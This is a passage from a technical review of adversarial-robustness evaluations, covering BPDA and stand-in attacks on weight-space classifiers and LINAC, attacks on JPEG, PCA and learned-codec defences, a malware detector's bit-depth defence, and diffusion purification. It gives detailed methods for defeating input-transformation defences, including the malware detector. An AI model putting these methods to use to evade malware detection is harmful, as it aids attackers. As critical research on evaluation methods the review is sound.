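The later version includes tests with AutoAttack, which at 32/256 reduced accuracy to 5% on Fashion-MNIST and 44% on MNIST. The best of the five specialised attacks had left 34.1% and 69.8%. Most of the apparent robustness on Fashion-MNIST, and a good part of it on MNIST, was therefore due to weak attacks. AutoAttack differs from the five in its losses, its step-size rule and its use of a gradient-free attack, so we cannot tell from these accuracies alone which difference mattered most.

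The segmented attack was sometimes stronger than AutoAttack. At 4/256 on MNIST, it reduced accuracy to 93.9%, while AutoAttack reduced it only to 96.8%. AutoAttack evidently missed some adversarial examples there, and may have missed others at 32/256. The 44% accuracy that remained on digits could partly reflect real protection from the fitting, but the attacks establish only that true robust accuracy is at most 44%.

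### A BPDA result that barely depends on the limit

The later version also reports a BPDA attack, which reduced accuracy on MNIST to 9.5% at a limit of 4/256 and 7.6% at 32/256. Increasing the limit eightfold lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. At 4/256, accuracy was 87 points lower under BPDA than under AutoAttack.

If these numbers are correct, nearly every digit has an adversarial example within 4 grey levels, and every other attack missed almost all of these examples. The weight-space classifier would then be extremely fragile, with lower accuracy at 4/256 than the 11.3% that the autoencoder-based classifier kept, apparently at 32/256.

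The shape of the curve suggests another explanation. With ten classes, guessing gives about 10% accuracy. A successful attack should push accuracy well below that, because it moves each image towards a wrong label. If it could fool nine digits in ten at 4/256, it should fool almost all of them when the perturbation limit is eight times larger. Accuracy that stays close to 10% is more typical of a classifier whose output is no longer related to the image. This could happen if the perturbed vectors lay far outside the range of the training data, or if the test did not refit the images in the usual way.

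A separate problem is that the attack used the identity function as its substitute for the fitting in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues justified that choice for processing steps whose output is close to their input, such as denoising. Fitting takes 784 pixels and returns 512 numbers that are not pixel values, so its output cannot be close to its input. An identity map between the two is also not defined, because the gradient with respect to φ has 512 entries and the attack needs one per pixel.

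An attacker could make the sizes match by padding the gradient with 272 zeros, but this would pair each fitted number with an arbitrary pixel. The identity would make more sense for a system that fits the image, renders it again from φ and classifies the result. Rendering returns approximately the original pixels, so the condition holds. A weight-space classifier reads φ directly, without rendering the image.

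However, a poor substitute cannot explain the low accuracy. As long as BPDA runs the real fitting in the forward pass, a bad backward pass only misdirects the search, which should weaken the attack. Arbitrary changes of 4 grey levels should do little harm to a digit classifier. The near-total collapse in accuracy therefore makes a fault in the forward pass or the evaluation more likely, though it does not prove one.

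Two checks would settle the matter. With the limit set to zero, the same code should return the normal accuracy of 97.6%. The saved images from the 4/256 attack should still be misclassified after a fresh ten-step fit, and every pixel should be within the limit. Without such checks, the AutoAttack results are much better evidence against inherent robustness than the BPDA results.

A more suitable substitute predicts the fitted weights from the image, so the gradient has an entry for every pixel. Kim and colleagues trained networks to do this.

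## Attacks that replace the fitting step with a learned stand-in

A stand-in model, trained to replace the fitting step, takes the image and produces an input for the classifier in a single pass. The attacker then runs PGD on the stand-in and the classifier as one network, following the gradient through both.

The attacker can score the outcome in two ways. Stand-in accuracy is the share of perturbed images the classifier still classifies correctly when the stand-in supplies its input. Refit accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the real fitting step processes the same images. Only refit accuracy measures how the system people would use performs. For one classifier, the two accuracies differ by almost 74 percentage points.

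### LINAC, a defence with a secret seed

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) designed a defence called LINAC (lossy implicit network activation coding) and then tried to break it themselves. LINAC fits a small network to each CIFAR-10 photograph in 320 steps. As usual, the network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, but LINAC discards this output. For each pixel, the classifier receives the 256 activations in the network's middle hidden layer in place of the three colour values. Its input is activations rather than weights, but computing them from the pixels still requires a fitting loop.

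The fitting starts from random weights and visits the pixels in random order. A secret 64-bit seed determines both, and the defender uses the same seed for every image. The attacker knows everything else, including the classifier's weights and training data, but without the seed can't run the transformation or see the system's output for a chosen image.

The classifier had no adversarial training and labelled 93.08% of unaltered test images correctly. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, not that the classifier is robust.

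Guessing the seed did not work. Across 100,000 random seeds, each tested on 100 images, the classifier's accuracy averaged about 30%. The best seed reached 57%, but with only 100 images per seed, the luckiest of 100,000 would reach about 50% even if all of them were equally bad.

They then computed perturbations on other models and transferred them. The table shows LINAC's accuracy under attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255. In each row, an image counts as robust only if it withstood four kinds of attack.

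| Model used to compute the perturbations | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 81.91 |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with the attacker's own seeds | 75.64 |
| Classifier adversarially trained under L∞ | 54.97 |
| Ten classifiers that read LINAC's reconstructed colours | 51.17 |
| Classifier adversarially trained under L2 | 39.20 |
| All 23 models together | 37.04 |

For the classifiers that take reconstructed colours as input, the researchers changed LINAC to return the fitted network's output. Because this output is approximately the same as the original picture, the identity function is a suitable substitute for BPDA to use.

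The most damaging single model was a classifier, unrelated to LINAC, that had been trained to resist small L2 changes. Perturbations that fool such classifiers tend to alter larger, more visible features, which may be why more of them remained after the fitting step.

### The bypass attack

Transfer from 23 models takes a lot of computation, so Rusu and colleagues also designed a more direct attack, which they call parametric bypass approximation:

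1. Take the defended classifier and freeze its weights.
2. Put a small trainable layer where LINAC would be. Theirs was a single convolution with 7,168 parameters, which computes 256 numbers for each pixel from the colours in the surrounding 3-by-3 square.
3. Train only this layer, on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training images, until the frozen classifier gives the right labels.
4. Run PGD or another attack on the layer and the classifier together.
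5. Give the perturbed images to the real system, with its secret seed, and count how many it still gets right.

With f for the frozen classifier and h for the new layer with parameters ψ, the third step solves

min E[ L(f(h_ψ(x)), y) ] over ψ

This formula trains the convolutional layer to produce whatever 256 numbers per pixel make the frozen classifier work. The formula does not include LINAC, so the layer never receives an example of LINAC's output and does not learn to imitate it. On unaltered test images, this bypass classifier reached 95.35% accuracy, compared with 93.08% for the real system. The higher accuracy is a sign that the layer is not copying LINAC, because LINAC's fitting step loses some detail that the layer can keep.

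PGD reduced the bypass classifier's accuracy to 0%. When the researchers passed the perturbed images through the real LINAC, 35.32% withstood every attack. They concluded that the classifier adds no robustness by itself and that LINAC's apparent robustness comes from the transformation. The 0% result supports the first conclusion, since it shows how easily the classifier fails when an attacker can steer its input through a simple layer. It doesn't show that an attacker can produce the same inputs through LINAC. On this evidence, the real system's robust accuracy is at most 35.32%, and it could be lower if some of those images failed under the transfer attacks, which the researchers totalled separately.

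AutoAttack, normally the strongest choice, was the weakest in the bypass attack, leaving LINAC with 68.34% accuracy, compared with 44.05% under PGD. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its component attacks fools the model under attack, here the bypass classifier. The other attacks used 10 or 20 restarts, which may have given them more chances to find a perturbation that also fooled LINAC. Under an L2 limit of 0.5, LINAC's accuracy was 61.23% against the bypass attack and 68.41% against attacks using the 23 transfer models.

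The same bypass attack reduced the accuracy of an older defence, Block Pixel Shuffle, to 0% under both the L∞ and L2 limits. Transfer attacks had left it with 21.17% and 69% respectively. Block Pixel Shuffle scrambles the pixels inside each 4-by-4 block in a secret order. This is a linear operation, so a linear layer can reproduce it exactly, but one convolution cannot reproduce LINAC's 320 steps of fitting. Part of LINAC's remaining 35% may therefore be due to a crude stand-in. Rusu and colleagues also plotted the decision boundaries around five test images. The bypass classifier's boundaries were much smoother than the real ones, and were sometimes closer to the image and sometimes farther away.

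### Evidence that the fitting blocks some perturbations

LINAC also provides some evidence for real filtering. Rusu and colleagues varied the length of the fit and attacked each version with perturbations computed on the classifier trained to resist L2 changes. These attacks did not use gradients through the fitting step, so bad gradients from that step cannot explain the differences between versions.

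| Passes over the image | Unaltered (%) | L∞ attack (%) | L2 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.74 | 49.01 | 70.65 |
| 10 | 93.08 | 44.06 | 74.19 |
| 50 | 95.87 | 35.90 | 78.06 |

Under the L∞ attack, longer fits made the system more accurate on unaltered images and less accurate on perturbed ones. The filtering explanation predicts this, because a short fit leaves out more of the perturbation, along with some detail that the classifier could have used. Under the L2 attack, accuracy on perturbed images rose with longer fits but stayed close to four fifths of the accuracy on unaltered images, so there is no sign of the same effect.

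A more extreme setting, with 100 passes and a classifier that read the reconstructed colours, removed the protection altogether. Accuracy on unaltered images was 96.91%, but BPDA attacks succeeded because a precise fit preserves the perturbation along with the picture.

These tests show what the fitting does to perturbations designed for another model, not to ones chosen to survive a short fit.

### Stand-ins that predict the fitted weights

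Kim and colleagues attacked weight-space classifiers, which take the fitted weights and biases of a small network as input. The fitting takes about 5,000 steps, compared with ten in Shor's image experiments. Kim's team considered backpropagating through so many steps computationally prohibitive.

They trained three kinds of stand-in to predict the fitted weights from the image:

- A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network.
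- A plain network trained to match the weights that the real fit had produced, with a second term in its loss that rewards correct classification.
- The same plain network with a third term, which trains its derivative as well as its output.

The third term is there because PGD uses only the derivative, and a stand-in can closely match a function's values while having a very different derivative. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11, while the slope of x is always 1.

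Measuring the real fit's derivative directly would mean changing the image slightly and fitting it again, at a cost of another 5,000 steps for each change. Kim and colleagues work backwards instead. They nudge the fitted weights by a small amount Δθ, render the image before and after, and call the difference Δx. The nudged weights fit the changed image, so a stand-in should respond to a change of Δx in the image with a change of Δθ in the weights. The extra term penalises any departure from this:

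L_der = ‖ (∂θ̂/∂x) Δx − Δθ ‖²

where θ̂ is the stand-in's prediction. Rendering a slightly different network thus replaces a whole new fit.

When they gave this term more weight, the error in the derivative fell and the attacks became consistently stronger, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. They take this as evidence that the loss of accuracy under attack also holds for the real system. That follows only if the refit accuracy fell too, since a stand-in can become easier to attack without matching the real fit more closely.

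The method also assumes that running the real fit on the changed image would produce the nudged weights. It might not, because many sets of weights produce nearly the same image and the fit stops after a fixed number of steps.

The earlier linear example, in which each step removes a share r of the remaining error in a pattern, shows how this could mislead an attack. With gradient descent, r is proportional to the square of how strongly the weights affect the pattern, so a pattern that the weights barely affect fits slowly. If a smooth pattern has r = 0.01 and a fine one has r = 0.000001, the weights affect the fine pattern one-hundredth as much, so they would have to move 100 times as far to fit it completely.

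A stand-in trained on nudged weights learns this large response, and its gradient directs PGD to the fine pattern. But 5,000 real fitting steps absorb only 0.5% of that pattern, so the real weights move half as far as they do for the smooth pattern. The attack would appear very effective on the stand-in but do little after refitting. We don't know whether Kim's stand-ins fail this way, but the example shows that better training on this term need not eliminate this difference.

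### Near zero on the stand-in, much higher after refitting

Kim and colleagues tested five weight-space classifiers: Inr2Vec, DWS, NFN, NFT and ScaleGMN. They differ mainly in how they process the weights. DWS, for instance, accounts for the fact that reordering a network's neurons doesn't change the image, and NFT uses attention, as language models do.

The researchers describe two settings. In one, the attacker knows the classifier completely but not the starting weights of the fit, and so cannot repeat the fit. For this setting, they report stand-in accuracy, using whichever of the three stand-ins gave the strongest attack. In the other, the tester also knows the starting weights and refits each perturbed image before classifying it. Each cell of the table gives accuracy (%) before and after the attack.

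| Images and scoring | Inr2Vec | DWS | NFN | NFT | ScaleGMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, stand-in | 89.0 → 0.0 | 75.5 → 0.0 | 90.8 → 0.2 | 98.4 → 0.0 | 94.8 → 0.0 |
| MNIST, refit | 89.6 → 38.2 | 88.5 → 21.6 | 92.2 → 67.4 | 99.0 → 48.4 | 97.7 → 73.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, stand-in | 78.7 → 0.1 | 74.6 → 15.2 | 79.3 → 0.3 | 83.8 → 0.8 | 82.8 → 10.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, refit | 78.6 → 69.3 | 70.7 → 58.9 | 80.1 → 70.6 | 84.5 → 61.6 | 83.9 → 75.7 |
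| CIFAR-10, stand-in | 35.1 → 0.5 | 39.6 → 0.4 | 41.5 → 0.2 | 48.9 → 0.2 | 48.6 → 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, refit | 38.3 → 32.7 | 36.6 → 35.0 | 47.6 → 42.1 | 57.8 → 44.6 | 56.0 → 50.5 |

With the learned stand-in, accuracy fell below 1% in 13 of the 15 cases. With refitting, accuracy on MNIST stayed between 21.6% and 73.8%, and no classifier on CIFAR-10 lost more than about 13 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues call the setting with unknown starting weights the realistic one and conclude from it that these classifiers are not robust. But a deployed classifier would still fit each image from its own starting weights, whatever the attacker knows, so its accuracy would be the refit accuracy. Rusu's attackers also lacked the seed, and Rusu's team still scored the bypass attack on the real system. LINAC's 35.32% therefore corresponds to Kim's refit rows, and the bypass classifier's 0% to the stand-in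 rows.

The near-zero figures support the narrower claim that these classifiers have little resistance of their own when a smooth network supplies the weights. They would apply directly to a system that saved time by predicting the weights with a hypernetwork instead of fitting them. They do not establish that the real system, which is slower because it fits the weights, fails on nearly every image.

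The refit figures are upper bounds on the real system's robust accuracy, because every refitted image that the classifier gets wrong is a genuine adversarial example, however poor the stand-in that produced it. On MNIST, DWS lost 67 points and NFT lost 51, which is enough to refute the claim that either is inherently robust. DWS lost only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, so the attack gives almost no information about its robustness there.

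In a summary for general readers, Kim and colleagues write that almost invisible changes reduced accuracy to "nearly zero", that 3D shapes showed the same weakness, and that existing defences gave little protection. For the three image datasets, the "nearly zero" result was obtained with the stand-in.

### Imperfect transfer or real filtering

The gap has two possible explanations. The stand-in may have led PGD to miss better perturbations, in which case the refit accuracy is too high. Or the real fit may remove most of what any attacker can add, in which case some of the robustness is real. Kim and colleagues' description of the result, "only part of it survives", fits either explanation.

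Two differences in accuracy suggest imperfect transfer, since neither would occur if the stand-in were an accurate copy. DWS classified 88.5% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly from the real weights but 75.5% from predicted ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the predicted weights gave the better result, 74.6% against 70.7%, as happened with LINAC's bypass layer.

Kim and colleagues argue that the learned stand-in is accurate because its predicted weights reproduce the perturbed image faithfully. This is a weak test here because the classifier takes weights as input, and two networks with quite different weights can produce the same image.

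The attack also used the stand-in both forwards and backwards, which had badly weakened attacks in the tests by Athalye's team.

The order of the datasets is also odd, because refitting left CIFAR-10 accuracy almost intact, and classifiers of photographs are usually easier to fool than classifiers of digits. The stand-ins may have imitated the fit less well on photographs, which have more detail to encode. Different perturbation limits could also explain the order, because researchers usually allow larger changes to digits.

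However, LINAC's results with short and long fits show that fitting can block perturbations from elsewhere, at least when it stops early. Kim's fits run for many more steps, so they should block less. But how much a fit leaves out also depends on the step size and the network.

The differences between classifiers don't establish whether the protection is real. If the fitting had erased the perturbations, all five classifiers should have kept most of their accuracy on MNIST, so some harmful part of the perturbations evidently reached DWS. ScaleGMN's 73.8% could mean that the fitting removed the perturbations made against it, that it is less sensitive to what remained, or that its stand-in was worse.

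### The experiment that would decide

As a quick first check, a tester can take each perturbed image that the classifier still gets right, fit one network to the original and another to the perturbed version from the same starting weights, and render both networks as images. If the perturbation is missing from the second rendering, the fitting step removed it. If it is still there, the fitting step preserved it, and the real weights must have changed in a less harmful way than the stand-in predicted. This check explains why particular perturbations failed, but it doesn't show whether better ones exist.

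An attacker could find better adversarial images by running BPDA with the real fit in the forward pass and the stand-in in the backward pass, and keeping any image that the real system gets wrong. The setting where the tester knows the starting weights already allows this. With 100 PGD steps, the attack would take 500,000 fitting steps per image. That is a lot of computation, but it is feasible for a sample of a hundred digits because the networks are tiny and Rusu and colleagues found that fits to separate images run efficiently in parallel. If ScaleGMN's accuracy on MNIST dropped from 73.8% to near zero, imperfect transfer would explain the higher figure. If accuracy stayed high with several different stand-ins and a gradient-free attack also failed, real filtering would be the more likely explanation, though still unproven.

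The same experiment would take less compute on LINAC, at 32,000 fitting steps per image. It would fall outside the original threat model because the attacker would need the seed, but Rusu and colleagues have published the seed, the code and the classifier's weights.

This attack would take the least compute on Shor's ten-step classifiers, at 1,000 fitting steps per image. Testers can also compute the exact derivative of the fit for these classifiers, so they could measure how far a stand-in's derivative is from the true one. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* does not cite Kim's attack, and it bases its concession that "a valid adversarial direction exists" on its identity-based BPDA test. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under that test was 16.7% at a limit of 4/256 and 15.9% at 32/256. As on MNIST, accuracy barely depends on the limit, which raises the same doubts. A test that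 used a learned stand-in in the backward pass and refitted every perturbed image from scratch before scoring would either strengthen the evidence for the concession or overturn it.

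## Compressing or cleaning the input before classification

Weight-space classifiers replace the image with fitted weights. Many other defences compress the image or remove noise from it, then pass the resulting image to an ordinary classifier. Their designers hope this will disrupt adversarial patterns while leaving natural images nearly intact.

Besides LINAC, their defence based on fitted networks, Rusu and colleagues attacked two older methods of this kind on CIFAR-10: principal component analysis (PCA), applied to whole images or to blocks, and JPEG compression. They tested JPEG at two settings, of which 10 appears to be the harsher. The table shows accuracy (%) with L∞ perturbations of at most 8/255. The last row counts an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

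| Attack | PCA, whole image | PCA, blocks | JPEG (23) | JPEG (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.10 | 96.39 | 88.15 | 81.17 |
| AutoAttack | 0 | 0 | 11.90 | 32.58 |
| PGD | 0 | 0 | 17.49 | 27.48 |
| Square Attack | 0 | 0 | 5.36 | 6.34 |
| All attacks | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 2.26 |

### PCA keeps what the classifier uses

PCA finds the directions along which the training images vary most. The defence keeps an image's components along those directions and discards the rest, which turns the image x into Px, where P is a projection matrix. This removes any perturbation at right angles to the retained subspace, but the attacker can still move the image in any direction inside it.

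The projection doesn't hide the gradient, because the chain rule gives the gradient of f(Px) with respect to x as P∇f, which ordinary backpropagation computes exactly. Rusu's team could therefore use standard attacks. For a linear classifier with weights w, the projection reduces the largest change an L2 attacker can make to the output from ε‖w‖ to ε‖Pw‖. If Pw is 90% as long as w, that change shrinks by only 10%, however few dimensions remain. The scaling law would predict a bigger loss because it assumes a random subspace, and PCA's subspace is far from random.

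Rusu and colleagues don't explain the 0% result, but the accuracy on unaltered images suggests a reason. It is about 96%, close to that of an undefended classifier, so the retained subspace must contain nearly everything a classifier needs. A classifier that receives only projected images also can't respond to anything outside that subspace, so the attacker can still perturb images in every direction to which the classifier is sensitive. In photographs, the leading components are mostly smooth patterns, and attacks restricted to smooth patterns had already worked well on ImageNet.

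### JPEG rounds waves instead of pixels

JPEG divides an image into 8-by-8 blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for most of the finer patterns.

At quality 10, the standard brightness table has a step of 80 for the flat tone. Raising a whole block by 8 grey levels adds 64 to that tone's strength, which is usually enough to round it to the next multiple of 80. The decoded block then changes by 10 levels, more than the attacker's 8. For the finest wave, the step is 255. In most photographs this wave's strength is close to zero, and it would have to pass 127 to round to anything else. An 8-level pattern matched to the wave adds only about 53, so JPEG erases it.

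Rounding also removes the gradient, so Rusu's team used BPDA for the gradient attacks. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, lowered accuracy more than either of them, which suggests that BPDA's gradients were not very useful here. No single attack reduced accuracy below 5%, but the attacks failed on different images, so together they reduced it to almost zero. With an L2 limit of 0.5, accuracy was about 60% under PGD at either setting and about 15% under all the attacks combined.

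A better substitute for the rounding makes the gradient attack much stronger. *Keep It Real*, the August 2025 study of compression defences from ETH Zürich, tested an ImageNet classifier behind JPEG compression against attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. Accuracy fell to 10.0% when BPDA used the identity function as the substitute, and to 0.2% when it used a network trained to imitate JPEG.

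The ETH team also tested a defence that applies JPEG 50 times in a row. Accuracy was 67.9% when the attack backpropagated through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when it backpropagated through only one. The extra rounds had damaged the gradient without removing much more of the perturbation. Perturbations computed through 25 rounds lowered the accuracy of an undefended classifier only from 80.6% to 78.9%.

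### Low-rank reconstruction

ME-Net, a 2019 defence, deletes pixels at random and fills them in by matrix estimation. Matrix estimation treats the image as a grid of numbers and assumes that a few row-and-column patterns can reproduce most of it. The reconstruction discards whatever doesn't fit those patterns.

Suppose a 32-by-32 grid consists of exactly eight such patterns. To a first approximation, a small change vanishes only if it is at right angles to all eight row patterns and all eight column patterns. Such changes span 24 × 24 = 576 of the 1,024 dimensions, leaving 448, or 44%. If those dimensions were random, an L2 attacker would keep about 66% of the original reach. The attacker may keep more, because adversarial perturbations tend to be simple images. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations work nearly as well with only the strongest fifth of their row-and-column patterns.

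Unlike PCA, matrix estimation takes its patterns from the image itself, so the attacker can also influence which ones it keeps. If a retained pattern is only slightly stronger than a discarded one, a small change to the image can swap them. An attacker can recover a gradient by averaging over many random deletions and treating the reconstruction as the identity function, since its output resembles its input. Rusu and colleagues list matrix estimation among the input transformations proposed as defences, many of which proved weaker than their designers thought.

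### A malware defence that rounds its features

Bit-depth reduction is the simplest of these methods, since it rounds each input value separately. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) uses it in a malware detector that describes each program file by 2,381 numbers, such as byte frequencies and counts of imported functions. The detector runs its network ten times with random neurons switched off and rounds more coarsely, from 8 bits to 6 or 4, when the outputs disagree more. For uncertain files, it also gives weight to a second prediction based on raw features.

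The defence cut the average success rate of five gradient attacks from 72.3% to 34.4%, with each attack succeeding between 31% and 37% of the time. Square Attack succeeded on 24.3% of files, BPDA with averaging on 31.5%, and an attack that uses only the output label on 18.7%. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi write that this consistency "indicates genuine robustness rather than gradient masking".

Similar success rates could equally mean that the attacks were all weak. Even without the defence, no attack succeeded on more than 75% of files, which suggests that they were. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so unless the testers added one, it should fool an undefended network almost every time, but it succeeded on only 72.6% of files. The limits for the other attacks also differed, at 0.3 for the single-step attack and 0.1 for PGD, so similar success rates don't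 show that the attacks were equally strong.

The BPDA attack, the only one adapted to the defence, did worse than ordinary PGD, which succeeded on 35.2% of files. It also stopped after at most 50 queries. A fully adapted attack would also be designed to lower the detector's uncertainty, so that the detector rounds less and gives the second prediction little weight. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi describe no attack designed to do this.

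The separate rates also don't show how many files withstood every attack. The combined success rate of the five gradient attacks would be about 37% if they all succeeded on the same files, and about 87% if they succeeded independently. On CIFAR-10, the JPEG results fell sharply when Rusu's team combined attacks this way.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also argue that rounding to b bits makes the detector insensitive to any change smaller than 2^(7−b), which is 8 for 4-bit rounding on a scale from 0 to 255. As with rounded pixels, this holds only for values in the middle of a rounding interval. For example, 119 rounds to 112, but adding 2 gives 121, which rounds to 128.

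### Learned codecs

A learned codec uses one neural network to compress an image into a short code and another to reconstruct the image. Some codecs learn to stay as close as possible to the original, which tends to blur fine texture. Others also learn to make the result look like a real photograph by inventing detail. The leaves on a tree come out sharp, but their details differ from the original.

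The ETH team suspected that this realism makes a codec harder to attack. They tested several codecs on ImageNet, in most cases using all 50,000 validation images. Hyperprior is designed to stay close to the original image, HiFiC is designed to look realistic, and CRDR has an adjustable realism setting. The table shows a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy (%), with attacks limited to an L∞ perturbation of 8/255. The attacks in the middle columns used 10 steps, and the one in the last column used 100.

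| Codec | Unaltered | Attack ignores codec | True gradients | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 27.2 | 78.7 | 3.2 | 0.02 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 56.8 | 6.7 | 32.2 | 8.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.1 | 8.6 | 33.6 | 12.1 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 57.4 | 23.9 | 50.8 | 26.6 |

Hyperprior's protection came from gradient masking. An attack using the codec's true gradients had no effect, and PGD did about as well with random numbers in their place. An attack that treated the codec as the identity function removed most of the accuracy. This substitution works because Hyperprior returns nearly the same image, perturbation included.

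CRDR alters the image more, so the identity function approximates it poorly and the true gradients work better. Gradients from a less realistic setting of the same codec lowered the high-realism figure slightly further, to 21.2%. The ETH team concluded that realism gives real robustness.

But ten steps is a short attack. On a subset of 5,000 images, the researchers gave PGD more steps, and CRDR's accuracy (%) kept falling:

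| PGD steps | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 20.8 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 19.2 |

At 8/255, most of the accuracy that the realistic codec had kept was due to stopping the attack early. High realism still has an advantage after 400 steps, most clearly at 4/255. Its higher starting accuracy (62% against 46%) explains only part of this advantage, because at 4/255 the classifier keeps 31% of its starting accuracy with high realism and 17% with low.

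CRDR also failed to help classifiers that were already robust. Placing it in front of 11 leading models from the RobustBench ranking lowered every model's accuracy under attack. The best model dropped from 51.1% to 46.0% at 8/255. The codec may discard features these models rely on.

### What diffusion purification removes

DiffPure and similar purifiers add noise that hides faint patterns in an image, then use a diffusion model that fills in plausible detail as it removes the noise. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) found that purification moved perturbed CIFAR-10 images further from the originals rather than closer to them, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.1 to 3.6.

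The protection comes from shrinking the differences between similar images. When Yuezhang and Wei purified many slightly different versions of an image using the same random noise, the results were far from the original but close to each other. Their distance from their common centre fell from 1.00 to 0.24. A perturbation that shrinks this much is less likely to move the image across a decision boundary.

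The shrinkage is uneven. Yuezhang and Wei analyse a simplified case in which images follow a normal distribution and each cleaning step moves the image towards more probable ones. Along a direction in which images have variance σ², a step of size h multiplies the perturbation by

1 − h/σ²

With h = 0.5, ten steps leave 95% of a perturbation along directions where the variance is 100, but only 0.1% where it is 1. The process works like gradual PCA and shares its weakness of preserving changes along the directions in which natural images vary most. Real diffusion models behaved similarly when measured.

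Adding more noise shrinks perturbations further. When Yuezhang and Wei raised the number of noise steps from 50 to 150, the share of a random perturbation that remained fell from 0.30 to 0.20, and accuracy under attack rose from 8.6% to 35.3%. The attacker knew the noise in advance in these tests, so the noise's unpredictability can't explain the gain.

### Exact gradients through the purifier

The exact-gradient attack that had cut DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 45.7% also worked on ImageNet. On 100 images, with perturbations of up to 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced accuracy to 22% for one classifier and 34% for another. The DiffPure paper had reported 40.9% and 44.4% for the same classifiers.

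BPDA with the identity function had broken many earlier defences, but it hardly worked against purification. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 86.1% under this attack, probably because a purified image is so far from its input. The ETH team trained a network to stand in for a diffusion purifier, but that attack failed too. They suspected that a network with one fixed output per image couldn't imitate a random process.

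Du's team also attacked a purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps towards images to which an energy-based model assigns high probability. Accuracy was 49.8% when the attack used BPDA and 6.1% when it used the exact gradient.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found several errors even in earlier attack code that was meant to use exact gradients. Some programs recomputed the purification at slightly different time steps during the backward pass, and others left out part of the path from input to output.

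The missing path matters most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the cleaning. Suppose each step moves the current image z towards the input x by gradient descent on (z − x)²/2. The gradient is z − x, so a step of size η adds η(x − z) to z, and raising x by 1 raises the result by η. Software that treats the inner gradient as a constant computes this effect as zero. Computing it correctly requires a second derivative, which standard tools leave out unless the user asks for it.

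MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy was 92.7%. With the corrected gradient, it fell to 25.8% when the system took a majority vote over 128 purifications. *TARO* (2026) reports the same mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, which cleans an image by optimising it at test time. The accuracy of CLIPure's two versions fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0%.

### Averaging out the randomness

A purifier gives a different result each time, so the measured accuracy also depends on how testers count a success. In three runs on the same 60 images, Du and colleagues measured accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58% when they purified each attacked image once. When they averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications, accuracy ranged from 55% to 58%.

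Averaging can raise or lower accuracy because it makes the more common outcome for each image nearly certain. This helps the attack on images it usually fools and the defence on the rest. Averaging lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 42.8% under Du's own attack on DiffPure, but raised it from 55.5% to 61.6% under an older attack, *DiffAttack* (2023).

The table compares evaluations of diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The purifiers, classifiers and test images vary, so differences of a few points mean little.

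| Evaluation | Gradient | How testers score an image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers | Approximate | One purification | 70.6 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 45.7 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average of 50 | 42.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of 10 | 39.5 |
| Yuezhang and Wei | Exact | One, with noise the attacker knows | 23.7 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any error in 10 is a failure | 17.2 |

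The 17.2% figure applies to an attacker who can keep resubmitting an image, as a spammer can. It also depends heavily on luck, because the attack runs for up to 100 steps and stops at the first success. If it checks ten purifications at every step, an image has up to 1,000 chances to be misclassified. An image with a 0.5% chance of error on each purification would almost certainly be misclassified at least once. Du's team avoid this problem by saving the attacked images and testing them again with new noise.

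Yuezhang and Wei's 23.7% measures something else. With unpredictable noise, their PGD attack left 71.9% accuracy, or 59.3% when it averaged gradients over several noise draws. They attribute the gap between these figures and 23.7% to gradient masking that averaging can't remove. As evidence, they report a similarity of only 0.17 (where 1 means identical directions) between the averaged attack's perturbations and the best ones they could find for a particular draw.

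That conclusion is too strong for a system that draws its noise after the attacker has chosen the image. The attacker then needs a single perturbation that works for most draws. For some images such a perturbation may not exist, and the randomness then gives real protection. The figures of about 40% to 43% are the more relevant upper bounds for such a system.

Attacks that handle the randomness better could still lower these accuracies. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all draws weakens an attack, so their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, it left 38.3% accuracy, compared with 39.5% for plain averaging, a difference of three images. Against another purifier, it was weaker than plain averaging, leaving 25.4% instead of 16.8%.

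Smooth perturbations reduced accuracy far more. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, which left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even under a majority vote. The attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the change to each pixel, so the result doesn't show how accurate DiffPure would be under a per-pixel limit of 8/255. But it is consistent with the finding that purification preserves the broad patterns in which natural images differ.

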